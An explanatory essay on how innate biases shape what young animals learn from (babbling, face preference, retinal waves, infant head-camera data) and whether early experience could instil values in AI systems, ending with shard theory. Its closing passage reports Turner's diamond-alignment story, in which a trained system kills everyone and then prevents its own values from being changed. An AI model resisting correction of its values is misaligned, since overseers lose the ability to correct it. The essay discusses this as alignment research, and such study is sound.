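# Self-generated developmental curricula as a model for specifying AI values

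## What innate behaviour contributes to learning, and what it means to specify a value

Innate behaviour is behaviour that an animal does not have to learn. Some of it substitutes for learning, as when a colt walks within hours of birth or a spider is born ready to hunt. Other innate behaviour helps the animal learn. A human infant babbles for months without communicating anything, and this gives it a great deal of experience of its own voice. Babbling is an example of innate data-generating behaviour, which is unlearned behaviour that produces or selects the experience from which the animal then learns.

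AI safety researchers would like to give AI systems good values, but nobody has managed to write good values down as a formula. Evolution seems to produce many specific adult abilities from a genome that holds very little information, partly by arranging what young animals see and do. Perhaps a designer could likewise shape what an AI system encounters early on instead of perfecting the formula. Whether the animal evidence supports this idea depends a good deal on what one means by a value.

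### The basic terms

A value here is something a learner comes to pursue for its own sake, and the test is what the learner does when circumstances change. A child who tidies her room while her parents pay her, and stops when the money stops, valued the money. If she carries on, she has come to value a tidy room, or possibly her parents' approval, and another change in circumstances could show which. Being good at tidying or able to talk about it isn't enough to show that she values a tidy room.

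A reward function is the rule that scores a learner's situations or actions and so reinforces some behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts and adjusts to a score, a programmer writes this rule or trains a second model to supply it. Innate drives, such as hunger and pain, are the counterpart in brains. What a learner comes to value can differ from what the reward function scores. The same payments could teach the child to love money, approval or tidiness. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a learner that did well in training pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

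The experience distribution describes which situations a learner meets, how often and in what order. A curriculum is an experience distribution that changes over training in a planned or regular order. The order can be regular without anyone planning it, as when a baby learns to sit, crawl and walk.

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that has roughly the full breadth of human ability and learns and chooses by the same principles as the human brain. Evidence from infants applies more directly to such a system than to a language model, whose experience is mostly text written by people.

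"Learning" is also ambiguous. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador notes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that his field uses the word for a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience within one lifetime. In machine learning, it means extracting statistical regularities from data, whatever their source, and storing them in a network's parameters. An artificial network that starts from random settings inherits nothing from ancestors, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. The early part of an AI system's training might therefore correspond to infancy or to the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it, and any argument from infants to AI systems needs to specify which.

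### How much a genome can hold

Why would evolution work through experience at all, when it could build the finished adult brain directly? One reason is lack of room. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte. Against this Zador sets the cost of listing every connection in the brain. There are about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 10³ synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), so about 10¹⁴ synapses in all. To say where one synapse goes is to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Hence:

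10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits per synapse ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

3.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 6 × 10⁵

The genome is about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain, a mismatch called the genomic bottleneck. Zador gives the shortfall as at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than his own figures support. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, counts only the cortex and gets five to six. The difference does not affect the argument. The estimate also understates the mismatch, because it leaves out the strength of each connection and assumes that the whole genome describes the brain.

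Only large brains have too many connections for the genome to specify individually. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits at one bit each. Its genome can carry about 2 × 10⁸ bits, roughly two thousand times what the table needs, and worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

The human genome therefore has to hold rules that a developing brain can use to build most of its connections, rather than a list of each one. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire up a grid of any size.

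The calculation limits the length of the innate specification, but a short specification can fix a lot of behaviour. It therefore does not show that little is innate, as people often conclude. An arbitrary wiring diagram needs 37 bits per synapse, but real brains repeat the same modules many times, so their wiring can be described more briefly. Shuvaev and colleagues used a network of about 2,000 parameters to generate the connections of a network of about 600,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits. The generated network read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, against about 98% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Reading digits is an easy task by current standards, so the result does not prove that a genome could encode a mind. It does show that a small genome need not mean a blank slate. Even Zador, who put the bottleneck at the centre of his argument, thinks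 that innate wiring accounts for most animal behaviour.

### Wiring, reward and data

A compact innate specification could act on a learner through its wiring, its reward, or the data it meets. Suppose that infants who can tell familiar faces from strange ones survive more often. Genes might contribute to that skill through the wiring, by building a circuit that already tells faces apart or needs only a few examples to start. They might act through the reward, by making the sight of a face pleasant, so that the infant learns whatever actions bring faces into view. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the mostly innate part of the brain that issues such drives the steering subsystem. Genes might also act through the data, with a reflex that turns the infant's eyes towards anything roughly face-shaped. A general-purpose visual learner, which isn't rewarded for looking, then learns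 from those sights to tell faces apart.

In a real animal, innate wiring, rewards and data overlap. A reflex needs neurons, so everything innate is wiring in a trivial sense, and an infant who enjoys faces will look at more of them, so the reward changes the data. Zador's own example of a short rule with a rich result is "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game. The rules determine who wins, which is a reward, while the games that the program plays against itself are its data. It is useful to sort cases by how the innate part changes what the learner ends up with, though some cases will fit two categories.

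### Faces, babbling and waves in the retina

Within minutes of birth, newborns prefer to look at a pattern of three dark blobs, two above and one below, that resembles eyes and a mouth. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face show a similar preference, according to the studies collected in *Face detection mechanisms*. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC is a crude innate sketch of a face that guides where the newborn looks. CONLERN learns what members of one's own species look like, and does not affect looking until about two months of age. On this theory, the sketch only has to point the learning system at the right things, and need not contain anyone's face. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes the older of the two mechanisms as guiding the cortex in this way.

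Psychologists still dispute how specific the innate sketch of a face is. Newborns also prefer other top-heavy patterns, and *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that this preference is gone by three months, so something more general than a face detector may be responsible. In that case the specification would be even simpler, because a bias towards top-heavy shapes would be enough if most of the top-heavy things near a newborn are faces.

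In babbling, the young animal produces its own learning data. *Cross-species parallels in babbling* (ter Haar, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an exploratory stage of varied, repetitive vocalising that needs no particular social or functional setting. Human infants produce roughly 3,500 speech-like sounds a day during their first year, and address more of them to nobody than to a partner. Deaf infants produce about as many, so hearing does not seem to drive babbling, but it does shape it. Well-formed syllables like "ba" arrive very late in deaf infants, and *Melodic and articulatory development is delayed in deaf infants aged 2–4 months* places the first differences within a few months of birth.

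Babbling also prompts adults to respond, and infants learn from the responses. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling as it happened, and the infants picked up patterns from the mothers' speech in their own sounds. Infants who heard recorded replies that were not timed to their babbling did not pick up the patterns. Still, some infants cannot vocalise until surgeons repair their airway, often around the end of the second year, and ter Haar and colleagues report that many of them then learn to talk within a few months. So babbling may help infants learn to talk faster without being necessary for it.

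The third example, retinal waves, is not behaviour in the ordinary sense. Before a young mammal's eyes open, cells in its retina fire in bursts that spread across the tissue as waves. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* that these waves in newborn mice resemble the visual motion the animal will later see as it moves. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* discusses recordings from living mice that show each wave reappearing in the superior colliculus, a region that receives signals from the retina. The rest of the visual system thus gets patterned input before the eyes open.

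Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, tested whether patterns of this kind could serve as training images. They replaced the biology with a rule that has three numbers in it:

- On a grid of points, a random fraction *p* are able to become active.
- A wave begins at a random spot and activates all the able points within a radius *r*.
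- After that, an able point joins the wave if at least *t* active points lie within distance *r* of it, and the wave runs until no more points can join.

They cut 10,000 small patches out of the resulting blotchy pictures and ran independent component analysis on them, a standard algorithm that looks for a code whose elements are as independent of one another as possible. It produced detectors for edges at particular positions and angles, which resemble both the detectors that the algorithm derives from photographs of forests and rocks and the cells that physiologists find in the primary visual cortex. Noise whose only structure was that nearby points had similar brightness produced no such detectors, so not every kind of activity works.

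This model is the clearest case of a tiny specification that works through data. Three numbers and a general learning rule produce a useful visual code, and the learning rule need not change when the eyes open. Behpour, Field and Albert (2021) stress this advantage in *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*. As a model, though, it shows only what waves could do, and Albert and colleagues accept that molecular cues lay down some of the structure first. Within the retina itself, cells develop their preference for lines at particular angles without waves or vision, according to *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map*.

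### Which data, in what order, and who selects them

"Shaping experience" can mean three different things, and writers on this topic tend to confuse them. Recordings from head cameras that infants wear at home help distinguish the three meanings.

A learner's data can be described by what they contain and how often it appears. *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) reports that infants under three months have faces in view for about 15 minutes of every recorded hour, or about 270 hours by three months of age. Two or three people account for more than 80% of the images with faces in them, which a machine-vision researcher would call a badly unbalanced dataset.

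The order of visual experience matters as well as its content. Infants see mainly faces at first. By their first birthday, faces are in view for only about six minutes an hour, and other people's hands, usually handling objects, have taken their place. Order also matters over seconds. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) describes experiments on chicks raised seeing a single moving object. The chicks learned to recognise objects well only when the view changed slowly and smoothly, as it does with a solid object.

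Who or what selects the learner's early input varies. The animal's own tissue generates retinal waves, without any choice. A newborn's reflex helps select faces, but a newborn can barely move, and most of what it sees is whatever a caregiver holds in front of it. Smith and colleagues credit the infant in their title. *A Dynamic Systems Framework for Gender/Sex Development* describes infant and parent as creating the curriculum together, which fits the babbling experiment better. Once the child can crawl and grasp, its own interests increasingly determine what it experiences.

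A developer who trains a language model on a fixed body of text controls all three. When a system learns by acting, each action affects what it encounters next, so the developer has less control over the data as the system gets more freedom.

### The inference from evolution to design

If evolution shapes what animals become partly by shaping what they experience, and does so with short specifications, can designers specify an AI system's values by shaping its experience instead of its reward?

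Not directly. What the young animals acquire in the three examples is an edge code, skill with faces and control of the voice, and none of these is a value in the sense defined above. Nor do the examples show experience replacing reward. An infant's drives operate the whole time that it is looking and babbling. Reward plays no part in the model of Albert and colleagues, but all that the model learns is how to encode edges. To get from here to values one needs three further claims:

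1. Experience can install a value.
2. The effect lasts.
3. The value survives a learner that selects its own data.

A designer who wants an honest AI system might fill its early training with honest dealing. This experience has given the system the value of honesty if it stays honest when a lie would benefit it and nobody would find out, but not if it has only become good at predicting what honest people say. To be worth using, the method must also take less work than writing the right reward, and describing the right experiences might take just as much.

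Even if early training leads the system to value honesty, later training could overwrite that value. Its developers will go on to train it for other things, and it may keep learning after release, which researchers call continual learning. A childhood habit can last a lifetime or vanish within a month at a new school, and we can't predict which just from knowing that it was learned from experience.

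A value could survive any later training that the designer chooses and still be lost once the system picks its own tasks, sources and company. A slight leaning towards honesty might lead the system to situations that strengthen the leaning, or its other interests might lead it elsewhere. Infants show how quickly control of the data can pass to the learner. Newborns are biased towards faces and see them for 15 minutes an hour, but within a year the child is on its feet and mostly looking at something else.

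## The view that innate biases work by choosing the learner's data

On one view, genes shape a mind mostly by selecting what the young animal learns from, and a fairly general learner acquires the rest from that data. The usual example is the newborn's bias towards face-like patterns, but faces are fairly easy to learn because caregivers keep putting theirs in front of the baby. Hands are a harder test because they change shape all the time, take up little of the scene and seldom stand out, yet infants notice them early and follow what they do. The view would be a good deal more plausible if a crude bias could enable a general learner to recognise hands from raw video.

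### Learning about hands from things that move other things

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, built a computer model to try this. The bias in their model is a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving part of the image reaches a part that was still, and the still part then moves or changes. Someone picking up a cup produces such an event. The detector contains no information about cups or hands, or even about objects. It divides each video frame into cells of 30 × 30 pixels and registers an event in a cell when four conditions hold:

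1. The cell has been stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion flows into the cell and then out of it within one second.
3. The cell becomes stable again for at least two seconds.
4. The cell looks different from how it looked before.

A hand that waves over a table fails the fourth condition, because the table looks the same afterwards. A person walking past also fails it. The detector found no events in videos that showed only people walking.

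The program then labels the patch of image around each event as a hand and follows the moving object for two seconds to collect more views. About 65% of these patches do contain hands. The program trains a standard image classifier on 2,500 of them, along with 2,500 patches from the surrounding area as examples of what a hand is not. After this step, 97% of what the classifier labels as hands are hands (its precision), but it finds only 2% of the hands in the videos (its recall), because it has learned little beyond what a hand looks like when it grasps something.

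The program then extends this narrow start by recognising hands either by their appearance or by their place at the end of a chain of body parts that runs from the face through the shoulder and arm. Each method supplies training examples for the other. If an arm in a familiar pose ends in an unfamiliar shape, the program learns that shape as a new example of how hands can look. If a familiar hand shape appears at the end of an arm in a new pose, the program learns the pose. It retrains on its own most confident detections, and after three rounds it performs almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had marked in the same videos.

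The model also learns from mover events to tell where people are looking. People tend to look at an object just before they touch it, so at the start of each event the model finds the actor's face with an existing face detector. It stores the face image along with the direction from the face to the point of contact, which is the presumed direction of gaze. For a new face, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. On 807 test images, each of an actor left out of that round's training data, its estimates came close to those of two adults who judged the same images.

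Ullman and colleagues also tried to teach the program about hands without the mover detector. Each alternative method proposed 2,500 patches, and they counted how many contained a hand:

| How the program chose patches | Patches that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Places that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Places likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
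| Places with a lot of motion of any kind | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

Training examples chosen by visual prominence, likely objects or person-like features included too few hands to train a useful detector. Examples chosen by general motion included enough to train a poor one, which had 27% precision at 2% recall, compared with 91% for a detector that learned from mover events in the same videos. Infants also see their own hands, but a detector trained on adults' views of their own hands never reached 5% precision on other people's hands handling objects.

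This is good evidence that a short specification can pick out a concept that is hard to find otherwise. But the experiment was small, using about 65 minutes of black-and-white video from a fixed camera, with a handful of actors. The general methods that found almost no hands date from 2002 to 2010, before large neural networks took over computer vision, so a general learner with far more data might still find hands. Besides the mover detector, the model also starts with a face detector, an ability to track moving things and a built-in tendency to look for hands in relation to faces. Ullman's team leaves open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn that sensitivity very early from something simpler.

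The innate specification can be short because the environment supplies the rest. In an ordinary home, the things that move other things are mostly hands. Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who see enough of a mechanical device that moves objects will come to expect hand-like behaviour from it. If so, the innate specification is for something that usually leads to hands, and an infant in an unusual home would end up with a different concept.

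The mover detector chooses data in a narrower sense than a newborn's reflex does. It determines which parts of the incoming video count as examples of the same thing, but it doesn't change the video itself, whereas the reflex turns the eyes and so changes what comes in. Real infants seem to do both, since hands that are handling objects also attract their gaze.

### Why an infant's view changes

The model depends on infants often seeing hands handle objects, and head-camera recordings show that hands replace faces in view over the first year. *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) traced the decline in faces through more than 72,000 scenes from 22 infants aged one to eleven months. According to Smith and Slone, people are still in view just as often for two-year-olds as for newborns. In over 85% of the images that contain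 hands, the hands are touching and manipulating an object, which is the kind of scene that a mover detector would pick up.

Smith and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the infant's own body. They say each new motor skill opens some "gates" to experience and closes others. A crawling baby can reach distant things, but it sees the floor as it crawls and has to stop and sit up to see anyone's face. Because a toddler's arms are short, a toy it picks up is close, large and near the centre of view, and hides some of the clutter behind it. The toddler's head also goes still, and the view lasts about four seconds. Adults often name the toy at that moment, when the toddler has one likely candidate for the word, whereas a ten-month-old at a crowded meal table has to work out which of many things "cup" refers to.

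Genes could therefore set up a curriculum largely by timing the growth of muscles and eyes, without specifying any preference about its content. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) applies this idea to early infancy as a whole. Human babies are helpless for so long that they learn about people before they can do much with things. By the same reasoning, animals that walk on their first day would get a different curriculum even if they were just as interested in faces.

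It is unclear from the recordings how regular this curriculum is. A head camera records what is in front of the child, who may be looking at only part of it. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* (2026) find that only 2–12% of children's visual attention goes to faces, and that the share depends on how many toys are available and how far away the parents are. *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* (2026) complicates the steady decline in faces that home recordings had generally suggested. The order in which infants meet faces and objects may depend partly on what the family is doing when the camera is on.

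A bigger gap is that the recordings show the order of infants' experiences but not whether that order matters. Smith and colleagues list this among their open questions. Infants whose sight doctors restored only after some months have lasting difficulties with faces, but this is evidence about the effects of missing experience, not of having the same experiences in a different order. Researchers can't test the effect of order directly because they can't rearrange a baby's first year.

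### Training machines on infant-like data

Researchers can rearrange the training of a neural network, and they can also check whether infants' experience is as poor a source of training data as it looks. The psychologist C. B. Mervis kept a diary of the objects her one-year-old son saw and the names he heard for them. Three objects dominated his experience of "duck": a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Mervis worried that he couldn't learn what a duck is from these. Most machine-learning researchers would share her worry, because they expect a learner to handle new examples better after seeing varied ones. Yet infants between six and twelve months already recognise new examples of a few common categories.

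Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, checked whether Mervis's son was typical. They counted how often individual objects from eight categories, including cups, spoons and chairs, appeared in head-camera images from 14 infants aged seven to eleven months at 87 mealtimes. On average, the most common object made up 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the top three made up 78%. Views of the same object varied; a cup could be upright, upside down, on the floor or half hidden. When the researchers linked images that looked alike, they found dense clusters of very similar images with fewer links between clusters, a pattern they call "lumpy".

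They then made lumpy training sets for image classifiers and compared them with uniform ones. The first comparison used computer renderings of objects such as cars, chairs and bottles. In the lumpy set, one object supplied 35% of the images in its category, while in the uniform set, six objects supplied a sixth each. Both sets contained 3,600 images, and the test used objects the networks had never seen. The second comparison used photographs of animals' faces. The uniform set had one picture each of 250 different animals per species, while the lumpy set had fewer animals and extra pictures of one of them.

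Across three kinds of network and 62 training runs, training on the lumpy sets improved recognition of new individuals in every combination. The estimated gain was 3.8 points of accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 4.8), which Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge is small. They don't yet know whether it comes from the uneven frequencies or from the varied views of one object, and they have not run the matching experiment on infants.

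The result is stronger evidence for the influence of early data than for innate selection of that data. The household owns only a few cups and the infant spends its days in the same few rooms, so its experience would be concentrated on a few objects whatever its genes.

Blurred early vision, by contrast, does come from the infant's own biology. Newborns see blurry, washed-out images, and their vision sharpens and gains colour over the first year. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, imitated this in networks that learn, without labels, to produce similar internal codes for altered versions of the same image. In the infant-like schedule, images start out nearly grey and blurred, then gain colour and sharpen in five stages each. Finally, the network learns to produce similar codes for neighbouring video frames, since these usually show the same thing.

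To test the networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the codes and measured its errors on images damaged with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. For colour alone, the gradual schedule had a normalised error of 84.8%, compared with 87.3% for random mixing of the five stages, 90.8% for full colour throughout, and 94.1% for the reverse schedule, from colour to grey. Nearly grey images throughout also did worse than the gradual schedule. With colour, blur and neighbouring frames combined, the error fell to 72.0%.

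Random mixing uses the same kinds of image as the gradual schedule, so the small gap of 2.5 points between them is an effect of order. The wrong order seems to hurt more than the right one helps. Matching neighbouring frames changes what the network learns from a given video, so it isn't a change of data in the same sense, and in an animal it would count as wiring.

The researchers also tried the infant-like schedule as a warm-up for the first 30% of training, followed by standard training that kept the matching of neighbouring frames. The images were about 35,000 frames from a camera on one child's head. Across four combinations of learning method and network, the warm-up always beat both a shuffled warm-up and standard training at recognising objects in the child's own videos. In one combination the scores were 63.0%, 56.3% and 54.9%, respectively. The warm-up also always did best at judging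 which of two things in a scene was closer. Results on other tests were mixed. Standard training did better on ordinary photographs in two of the four combinations, and on black silhouettes in one, by 54.4% to 41.1%. Cai and colleagues describe their method as consistently better than standard training, which overstates their results. They chose the 30% by searching for the value that worked best, though evolution presumably does something similar.

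### Whether evolution changes what learners take in or how they learn

Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, propose a general theory that would extend the view beyond individual cases. They divide mental processes into central and peripheral ones. The central processes are inference and memory, which form lasting links between what an animal perceives and what it does. The peripheral processes, which they compare to scanners and printers, are perception and the control of movement, along with the attention and motivation that regulate both. They argue that natural selection has specialised the peripheral processes a great deal and the central processes little, if at all.

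The proposed mechanism is the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first had to learn later acquires a genetic basis. Suppose squirrels move to a place where the only food is a nut that is hard to crack. Some squirrels learn to crack it, and selection then favours any mutation that helps them learn this faster. The question is whether such mutations make the squirrel better at learning in general, better at learning about nuts, or just more inclined to notice and bite nuts.

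Heyes and colleagues report that a result that once seemed to show that evolution had specialised learning itself has not held up. In 1966, John Garcia and his colleagues reported that rats readily learn to avoid a flavour that precedes illness, and lights and sounds that precede an electric shock, but have trouble with the opposite pairings. However, rats do learn to avoid a flavour that precedes shock if the interval between them is longer. They also learn that other cues predict illness, which becomes clear when experimenters measure freezing and avoidance of a place as well as drinking. Their response depends on the outcome they expect, whatever the cue was. They make faces of disgust when they expect nausea and freeze when they expect pain.

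The case of language suggests one reason why selection would favour the periphery. In a simulation that Heyes and her co-authors describe, learners evolved innate biases towards the grammar of their language when the language stayed the same for hundreds of generations. When the language changed at least as fast as the genes, the biases disappeared because they fitted an earlier form of it. The physical demands of producing and hearing speech stay much the same across languages, so an innate specialisation for them could last. On this argument, evolution can specify only what stays stable for long enough, and a learner has to pick up the rest.

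Imitation fits the theory too. A study of more than 100 newborns in Brisbane tested nine actions and found no imitation of any of them, although psychologists had long believed that newborns copy facial expressions. Humans pay special attention to faces and moving hands from infancy, which could make them better imitators later. This is close to what the mover model assumes.

The theory has weaknesses, most of which Heyes and colleagues acknowledge. The rat experiments remove the evidence for specialised central learning but do not rule it out. Selection experiments have produced a Baldwin effect in laboratory fruit flies. After 45 generations, the flies learned faster to avoid flavours paired with bitter quinine, but nobody knows whether they had become better learners or more sensitive to its taste. Few other cases of the Baldwin effect have direct evidence.

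Even if the theory is right, it supports the data view less than it might seem to, because "peripheral" covers far more than the choice of data. A rat's expression of disgust is a peripheral output, but it does not select data for the rat to learn from. Motivation is also peripheral, so someone who thinks innate drives determine values could accept the whole theory and say that the drives are the part of the periphery that matters.

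### Fear of snakes, or attention to snakes?

Fear of snakes, like a rat's aversion to a flavour, is close to a value, because it affects what the person or animal avoids. People's phobias often concern snakes and spiders, which threatened their ancestors, and seldom guns or electrical sockets, which are dangerous now. The psychologist Martin Seligman explained this by "preparedness", the idea that evolution shaped fear learning to connect snakes with harm more readily than flowers. If he was right, people should need fewer electric shocks to learn to fear snakes than flowers, lose the fear of snakes more slowly once the shocks stop, and keep it even when an experimenter tells them that no more shocks are coming.

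Some early experiments supported his claims, but according to Heyes and colleagues, later ones mostly did not. Experiments have rarely found faster learning, and instructions do reduce the fear. The evidence for slower loss of fear seemed stronger, but a systematic review found that most of the positive results came from a single laboratory and that a large majority of all studies found no difference.

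The finding that snakes attract attention without any learning has held up. People orient to pictures of snakes before the pictures have been paired with any shock. Infants aged six to nine months show a greater drop in heart rate when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, which indicates attention, since fear would normally raise the heart rate. Sotala (2020), in *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes*, summarises the resulting account, in which the innate bias is in what people notice and the fear system has no special bias of its own. A person who notices the snake rather than the grass around it is more likely to connect the snake with whatever happens next.

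Lovibond and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Participants first saw pictures one at a time, some of which came with electric shocks. They then saw pictures in pairs, each including one picture that had come with a shock. One pair combined, for example, a snake and a mushroom, and the other combined two harmless things, such as a mountain and a flower. In the snake pair, the picture that had come with a shock was the snake for half of the participants and the mushroom for the other half. If people are especially good at learning to fear snakes, only participants who had received shocks with the snake should react more strongly to the snake pair than to the harmless pair. If snakes just grab attention, both groups should react more strongly to the snake pair, which is what the experiment found.

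This counts against a special ability to learn fear of snakes. It counts less against an innate fear, because a mild existing fear would also add to people's reaction, whichever picture had come with the shock. The infants' heart rates are better evidence on that point. They favour an explanation based on attention, though Heyes and her co-authors would like measurements of brain activity to confirm this.

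One could reply that the distinction matters less than it seems. Sperber, in *Instinct or gadget*, objects that Heyes, in earlier work, treats evidence that people acquire a skill from their culture as evidence that the skill did not evolve. The same objection applies to the fear of snakes. If people notice snakes because noticing them helped their ancestors learn to fear them, then the fear has an evolved basis even though each person learns it. The data view is most attractive in cases like this, where a simple bias in attention leads most people to the same fear.

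But paying attention to snakes doesn't by itself make a child afraid of them. In the conditioning experiments the fear comes from the shock, and pain is an innate drive. Heyes and colleagues list as an open question whether infants can connect snakes with good outcomes more easily than with bad ones. If good outcomes work at least as well, the same bias could help make one child terrified of snakes and another want one as a pet, depending on what happened while they were looking. The bias would make strong feelings about snakes likely, and the child's drives and experiences would determine what those feelings are.

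The aversions of the rats and flies also affect what an animal avoids, and they too begin with something unpleasant, such as illness, shock or a bitter taste. Most of the other evidence concerns perceptual abilities and skills. The mover model learns to find hands and follow gaze, but it has no wants. The networks that learned from infant-like images got better at recognising objects and judging depth. Infants prefer some sights to others, including faces and patterns of moderate complexity, but researchers treat these preferences as causes of what infants learn, not results of it. Heyes and her co-authors discuss what people want, but their evidence is that humans choose social activities over solitary ones more often than chimpanzees do. They suggest that humans inherit this motivation, and they don't trace it to anything infants see.

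## Proposals to give AI systems values through their early experience

Crude innate biases and drives can combine with experience to produce something as specific as a fear of snakes. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that people acquire most of their values in roughly this way. Turner later described how a developer might use the theory to train an AI system. Other researchers have proposed raising AI systems in simulated worlds or among people.

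### Why genes can't refer to most of what people value

Shard theory relies on Turner's argument about what a genome can refer to. A designer who wants an AI system to value trees would have trouble writing a rule that scores the system by how many trees it believes exist. The system will presumably learn what a tree is, but the designer has to write the rule before training, when the system has no concept of a tree, and can't know which parts of the network will come to hold one.

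Turner thinks the genome faces the same problem. A person's concept of death forms during their life, in neurons that no gene could have picked out beforehand, so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. They also can't build one that detects when someone is thinking about cheating on a partner or has met a person of higher status. Genes can only use signals that arrive at a predictable place. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in much the same place in everyone, so genes could attach a crude detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

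This limit is different from the genomic bottleneck, because even a genome a million times longer could not easily encode where a concept is in the brain when that depends on what the animal learns.

Turner thinks evolution may have overcome the obstacle in a way that designers could copy, or in a way they couldn't, or the genome may not refer to such concepts at all. He believes the third, which would be good news for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It would mean that people come to care about their friends without anything in their genes that identifies a friend.

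One objection is that brains develop in similar ways. If the concept of a person nearly always formed in the same spot relative to the areas that process vision, genes could connect that spot to reward. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual spot would not find the concept, and blind people would lose any concern for others that depended on the circuit. He first put the chance that evolution built such a circuit at under 4%. His estimate that genes can detect at least several interesting kinds of thought rose to about 8% after a conversation, and later fell to 3%.

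These numbers look too confident. Animals found food and avoided danger long before they had large learning brains, and the older systems that regulate the body already register states such as hunger. Genes could tie new learning to those signals without locating any concept. Turner largely accepts this, though he doesn't see how it makes love of family easier to specify. Some human biases are also heritable, and shard theory doesn't yet explain how genes produce the differences between people. Genes might change the strength of a reward or the speed of learning, which would be compatible with Turner's argument.

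### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner illustrate the rest of the theory with a baby who likes juice. The baby's genes make sweet tastes rewarding but contain no information about juice pouches.

1. A pouch is in front of the baby, who flails about, gets hold of it and tastes juice. The reward strengthens whatever in the brain had just contributed to the action, including something like "if there is a pouch in view, grab it".
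2. Another time the pouch is off to one side. The baby turns, sees it, grabs it and drinks, so the reward now strengthens looking around for juice as well.
3. Meanwhile the baby's brain has been learning to predict what it will see and hear, and so has built up a model of its surroundings that includes things out of sight. When the child goes to the kitchen because there is juice there, and finds some, the reward strengthens planning of this kind.

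The child now has what Pope and Turner call a juice shard. A shard is a set of learned influences on choice that becomes active in situations like the ones where reward formed it. When the juice shard is active, it favours plans that the child expects to lead to juice. Other shards favour other plans, and the child's choice depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

More complicated values are supposed to form in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, the person values the friendship.

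Shard theory keeps a role for reward, but experience determines what the reward attaches to. Two children can get the same reward from a sweet taste, but one may grow up wanting juice and the other mangoes because of what was in the house. The child does not have to want reward itself. Reward shapes the child into someone who eventually makes plans to get juice.

According to shard theory, values generally begin as habits of choice tied to particular situations. A person might want pretzels only when walking past a bag of them, for example. Testing whether someone values pretzels would therefore require checking a range of situations, and the answer could differ in each.

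Psychology gives the theory some support. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) compares it with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the kind of learning in the experiments with rats and shocks. It also finds that the theory doesn't address top-down influences, such as when people change what they want by thinking about it or being told something. These influences could make values less tied to the situations in which they formed. The evidence from AI systems that Turner cited in 2022 was informal. He had watched videos of agents from research on goal misgeneralization and considered their behaviour weak to moderate evidence for the theory.

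### A training story about diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner uses the theory to describe how developers might train an AI system to want diamonds, and to keep wanting them once it is much more intelligent than people. He chose diamonds because they are simpler than human values. In his story the system kills everyone, but the training still counts as a success because the system then makes a great many diamonds.

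The training has four stages:

1. **Concepts.** The system learns to predict a large body of images, text and other data, and then to imitate people moving around in simulations. The data contains more about diamonds than usual, and includes people walking towards diamonds because they want them.
2. **First rewards.** Developers reward the system for approaching a diamond. They penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond.
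3. **Harder tasks.** The system solves mazes, wins chess games and so on. Each task ends near a diamond, with a reward.
4. **Self-protection.** The system comes to understand its own training. It realises that if its values change it will end up with fewer diamonds, and so it prevents them from changing.

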